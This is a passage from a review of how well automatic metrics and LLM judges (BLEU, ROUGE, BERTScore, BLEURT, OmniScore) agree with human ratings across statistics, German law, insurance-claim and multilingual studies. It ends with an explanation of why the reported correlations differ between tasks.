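Long answers cause the same problem in English. Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, studied models that answer questions from documents supplied with the instruction. The usual measures for this task are exact match, which requires a response identical to the reference, and F1 over shared words. Both were unreliable because the models included extra information in their answers.

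Adlakha and colleagues recommend other simple measures of word overlap, which correlated highly with human judgements. They assess correctness separately from faithfulness, which is whether the supplied documents support the response.

Recall is an overlap measure that does not penalise extra words, but a response that named ten cities including Paris would also get full marks.

### Answers to statistics problems

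Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff (2026), in *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?*, tested BLEU and BERTScore on 50 statistics questions, each answered by five versions of three small models. This makes 250 answers. Human judges scored them from 0 to 5 for correctness, explanation and reasoning, and the researchers averaged the judges' scores. They then calculated a pooled Kendall tau over all the answers:

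| Method | Correctness | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| BERTScore | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Best LLM judge (fine-tuned Llama 3) | 0.47 | 0.54 |

With 250 independent answers and no real relationship, tau would have a standard error of about 0.04 (calculated). BERTScore's 0.02 is therefore statistically indistinguishable from zero, and BLEU's 0.10 is only weak evidence of a relationship.

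Pooling the model versions explains a small part of BERTScore's result. When calculated separately for each version, its tau with the weighted total ranged from −0.05 to 0.25 and averaged 0.10 (recalculated).

Two of the paper's examples show that similarity to a reference can fail to reflect correctness. In the first, the reference answer to a probability question is 0.375 and the response gives 3/8, which is the same value written differently. In the second, the reference solves a gambling problem with a Markov chain and gets 0.25. The response also uses a Markov chain and much of the same vocabulary, but gets 0.0519.

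DeepSeek, one of the three LLM judges, also misjudged the second example, giving the wrong solution 3.5 out of 5 for correctness. All three judges were small models that had also written some of the answers, so these figures are weak evidence of how well current judges perform.

### German legal reasoning

In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) found much higher correlations on German law exams. They had people grade 45 solutions to 15 cases. For each case, one solution came from a person working without AI, one from a person using AI and one from a language model. Three graders marked each solution without knowing who had written it. These are pooled Pearson correlations with the graders' mean mark:

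| Method | Solutions | r | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 45 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.82 |
| ROUGE | 45 | 0.68 | 0.48 to 0.81 |
| BERTScore | 15, all by language models | 0.59 | 0.11 to 0.85 |
| LLM judge (GPT-5.4-mini) | 45 | 0.76 | 0.60 to 0.86 |

(The intervals are calculated with the Fisher method.)

On the 15 solutions by language models, ROUGE correlated at 0.68 with the human marks, slightly higher than the judge's 0.64. ROUGE was clearly useful here, though 15 solutions are too few for the difference to be meaningful.

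Nagl and colleagues attribute this to the form of the essays. German law students learn to state a rule, define its terms, apply them to the facts and conclude, citing the relevant paragraphs of the law. A good solution therefore shares many phrases with the reference. The graders also used a rubric based on the reference solution, so their marks should depend partly on how closely an essay resembles it.

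Length probably contributed as well. BLEU's average scores ranked the 12 language models in the study almost exactly by output length, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95 (recalculated from the published averages). The two models with the lowest human marks were among the three with the shortest outputs. The researchers report that controlling for length weakened the overlap metrics' correlations but didn't remove them.

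The study also compared the metrics with the LLM judge on thousands of ungraded answers. ROUGE's correlation with the judge on individual answers was 0.69 for the 15 cases, 0.52 for 581 published exam cases and 0.25 for 531 short legal questions. The short questions require a yes or no with reasons, so an answer with the wrong decision can use nearly the same words as the reference.

On the short questions, the 12 models' average ROUGE scores had a correlation of −0.28 (recalculated) with their average scores from the judge, although the correlation over single answers was positive. Llama 4 had the highest average ROUGE score but was among the four models the judge rated lowest.

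The judge could be giving text higher marks just because it resembles the reference, which would inflate these figures. Nagl and colleagues argue against this because, on the 45 graded solutions, the judge's marks fell relative to the human marks as overlap with the reference rose. But that would also happen if the judge used a narrower range of marks than people did, and the published averages suggest it may have.

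### Insurance claims and BLEURT

Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, tested nine automatic methods, including BLEURT, on car warranty claims. A model takes a customer's complaint and its cause as input and outputs a repair, such as "replace tire". People scored how closely each repair matched the recorded one, in six steps from 0 to 1.

| Method | Spearman's rho | Kendall tau |
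|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| LLM judge (GPT-4o mini) | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| BLEURT | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| BLEU, by sentence | 0.58 | 0.47 |

The paper compares each method, including the LLM judge, with human judgements. It reports correlations over individual outputs but doesn't give the number of outputs. Its main comparison of models used 200 claims checked by people.

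The embedding method, which uses the same model and formula as SemScore, has the highest rho. The judge has the highest tau, possibly because it used the same six-step scale as the raters and so produced similar ties.

BLEURT did slightly better than BERTScore and clearly better than BLEU. This is useful evidence from 2026, but only about short texts. The BLEURT checkpoint accepts 128 tokens, far too few for most responses to open-ended instructions. The raters also judged similarity to the reference, which BLEURT measures, whereas people who rate open-ended responses usually judge quality.

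As in the medicine examples, one changed word can matter a lot, because "reseal timing cover" and "replace timing cover" involve different work and costs. The LLM judge was sometimes too strict. In a manual check, 19 of 81 predictions that it scored below 0.8 meant the same as the reference.

### A newer learned metric

*Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (Alam, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) presents OmniScore, a family of small models trained to predict ratings, as BLEURT is. The training ratings came from GPT-4.1 instead of people and covered about 564,000 texts in 107 languages. Unlike BLEURT, OmniScore can also work without a reference.

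The researchers tested it on 8,617 texts in six languages, each rated by two people from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The best version was off by 0.78 points on average, compared with 0.92 for Gemini 3 Flash, the better of two LLM judges.

These errors are hard to compare with the correlations of other metrics. The average human rating was 4.33, so a constant metric, like the one in the translation tests, might also have a fairly small error. The main results include neither a constant metric nor BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore or BLEURT. The test texts are answers to questions, translations, summaries, headlines and paraphrases. Chat responses appear only in the training and development data, so the test doesn't show how well OmniScore rates responses to open-ended instructions.

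### LLM judges vary too

Some models agree with humans less than the judges in the Arabic and legal studies did. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, rate 300 responses by a version of GPT-2. The responses answered 100 questions on facts, mathematics, reasoning, writing and following instructions. The two models' ratings had Pearson correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the mean ratings of nine humans.

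Noise in the human ratings can't explain this, because the average correlation between two raters was 0.97. The judges were also very consistent. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses. Consistent scores are therefore poor evidence that a judge agrees with people.

### Why the same metric scores near zero and 0.7

The studies report different correlation coefficients, so their figures must be converted before they can be compared. If scores are normally distributed, r = sin(πτ/2). The table applies this formula to the two studies that report τ. The converted values are approximate, especially where there are many ties.

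| Study | Outputs | Level | BLEU, r | BERTScore, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagarkar and colleagues | 250 answers | pooled | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Al-Matham and colleagues | 254 questions, 22 models | not stated | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Nagl and colleagues | 45 solutions (15 for BERTScore) | pooled | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Mo and colleagues | number not stated | pooled | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The choice of coefficient explains little of the gap, which remains after conversion. Chance isn't enough to explain it either, because BLEU's interval in the legal study starts at 0.51, while the upper limit for the statistics problems is about 0.28 (calculated). The level at which correlations are computed can matter a great deal, as in the air traffic control study, but both correlations here are pooled over single outputs.

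The task explains more. The insurance raters scored similarity to a reference, and the legal graders used a rubric based on a reference. In the statistics study, the final answer counted for 40% of the human score, and a single wrong number can make that answer incorrect.

The way a metric treats length can raise its correlation with human judgements in one study and lower it in another. In the Arabic study, overlap metrics gave relatively high scores to a terse model that people rated poorly. In the legal study, the weakest models wrote short solutions, so penalising short texts brought BLEU closer to the human marks.

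The range of quality in the sample also matters. In the legal study, the language models' average human marks ran from 20 to 78 out of 100. In the Arabic study, 16 of the 21 models had averages between 2.15 and 2.56 out of 3. Suppose a metric has a correlation of 0.70 with human ratings, and a second sample has half the spread in quality but the same amount of error in the metric. The correlation falls to

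0.70 × 0.5 / √(1 − 0.70² + 0.70² × 0.5²) = 0.44

although the metric is no worse at measuring quality. A fair comparison between tasks would need samples with a similar spread, and the same question put to the raters.
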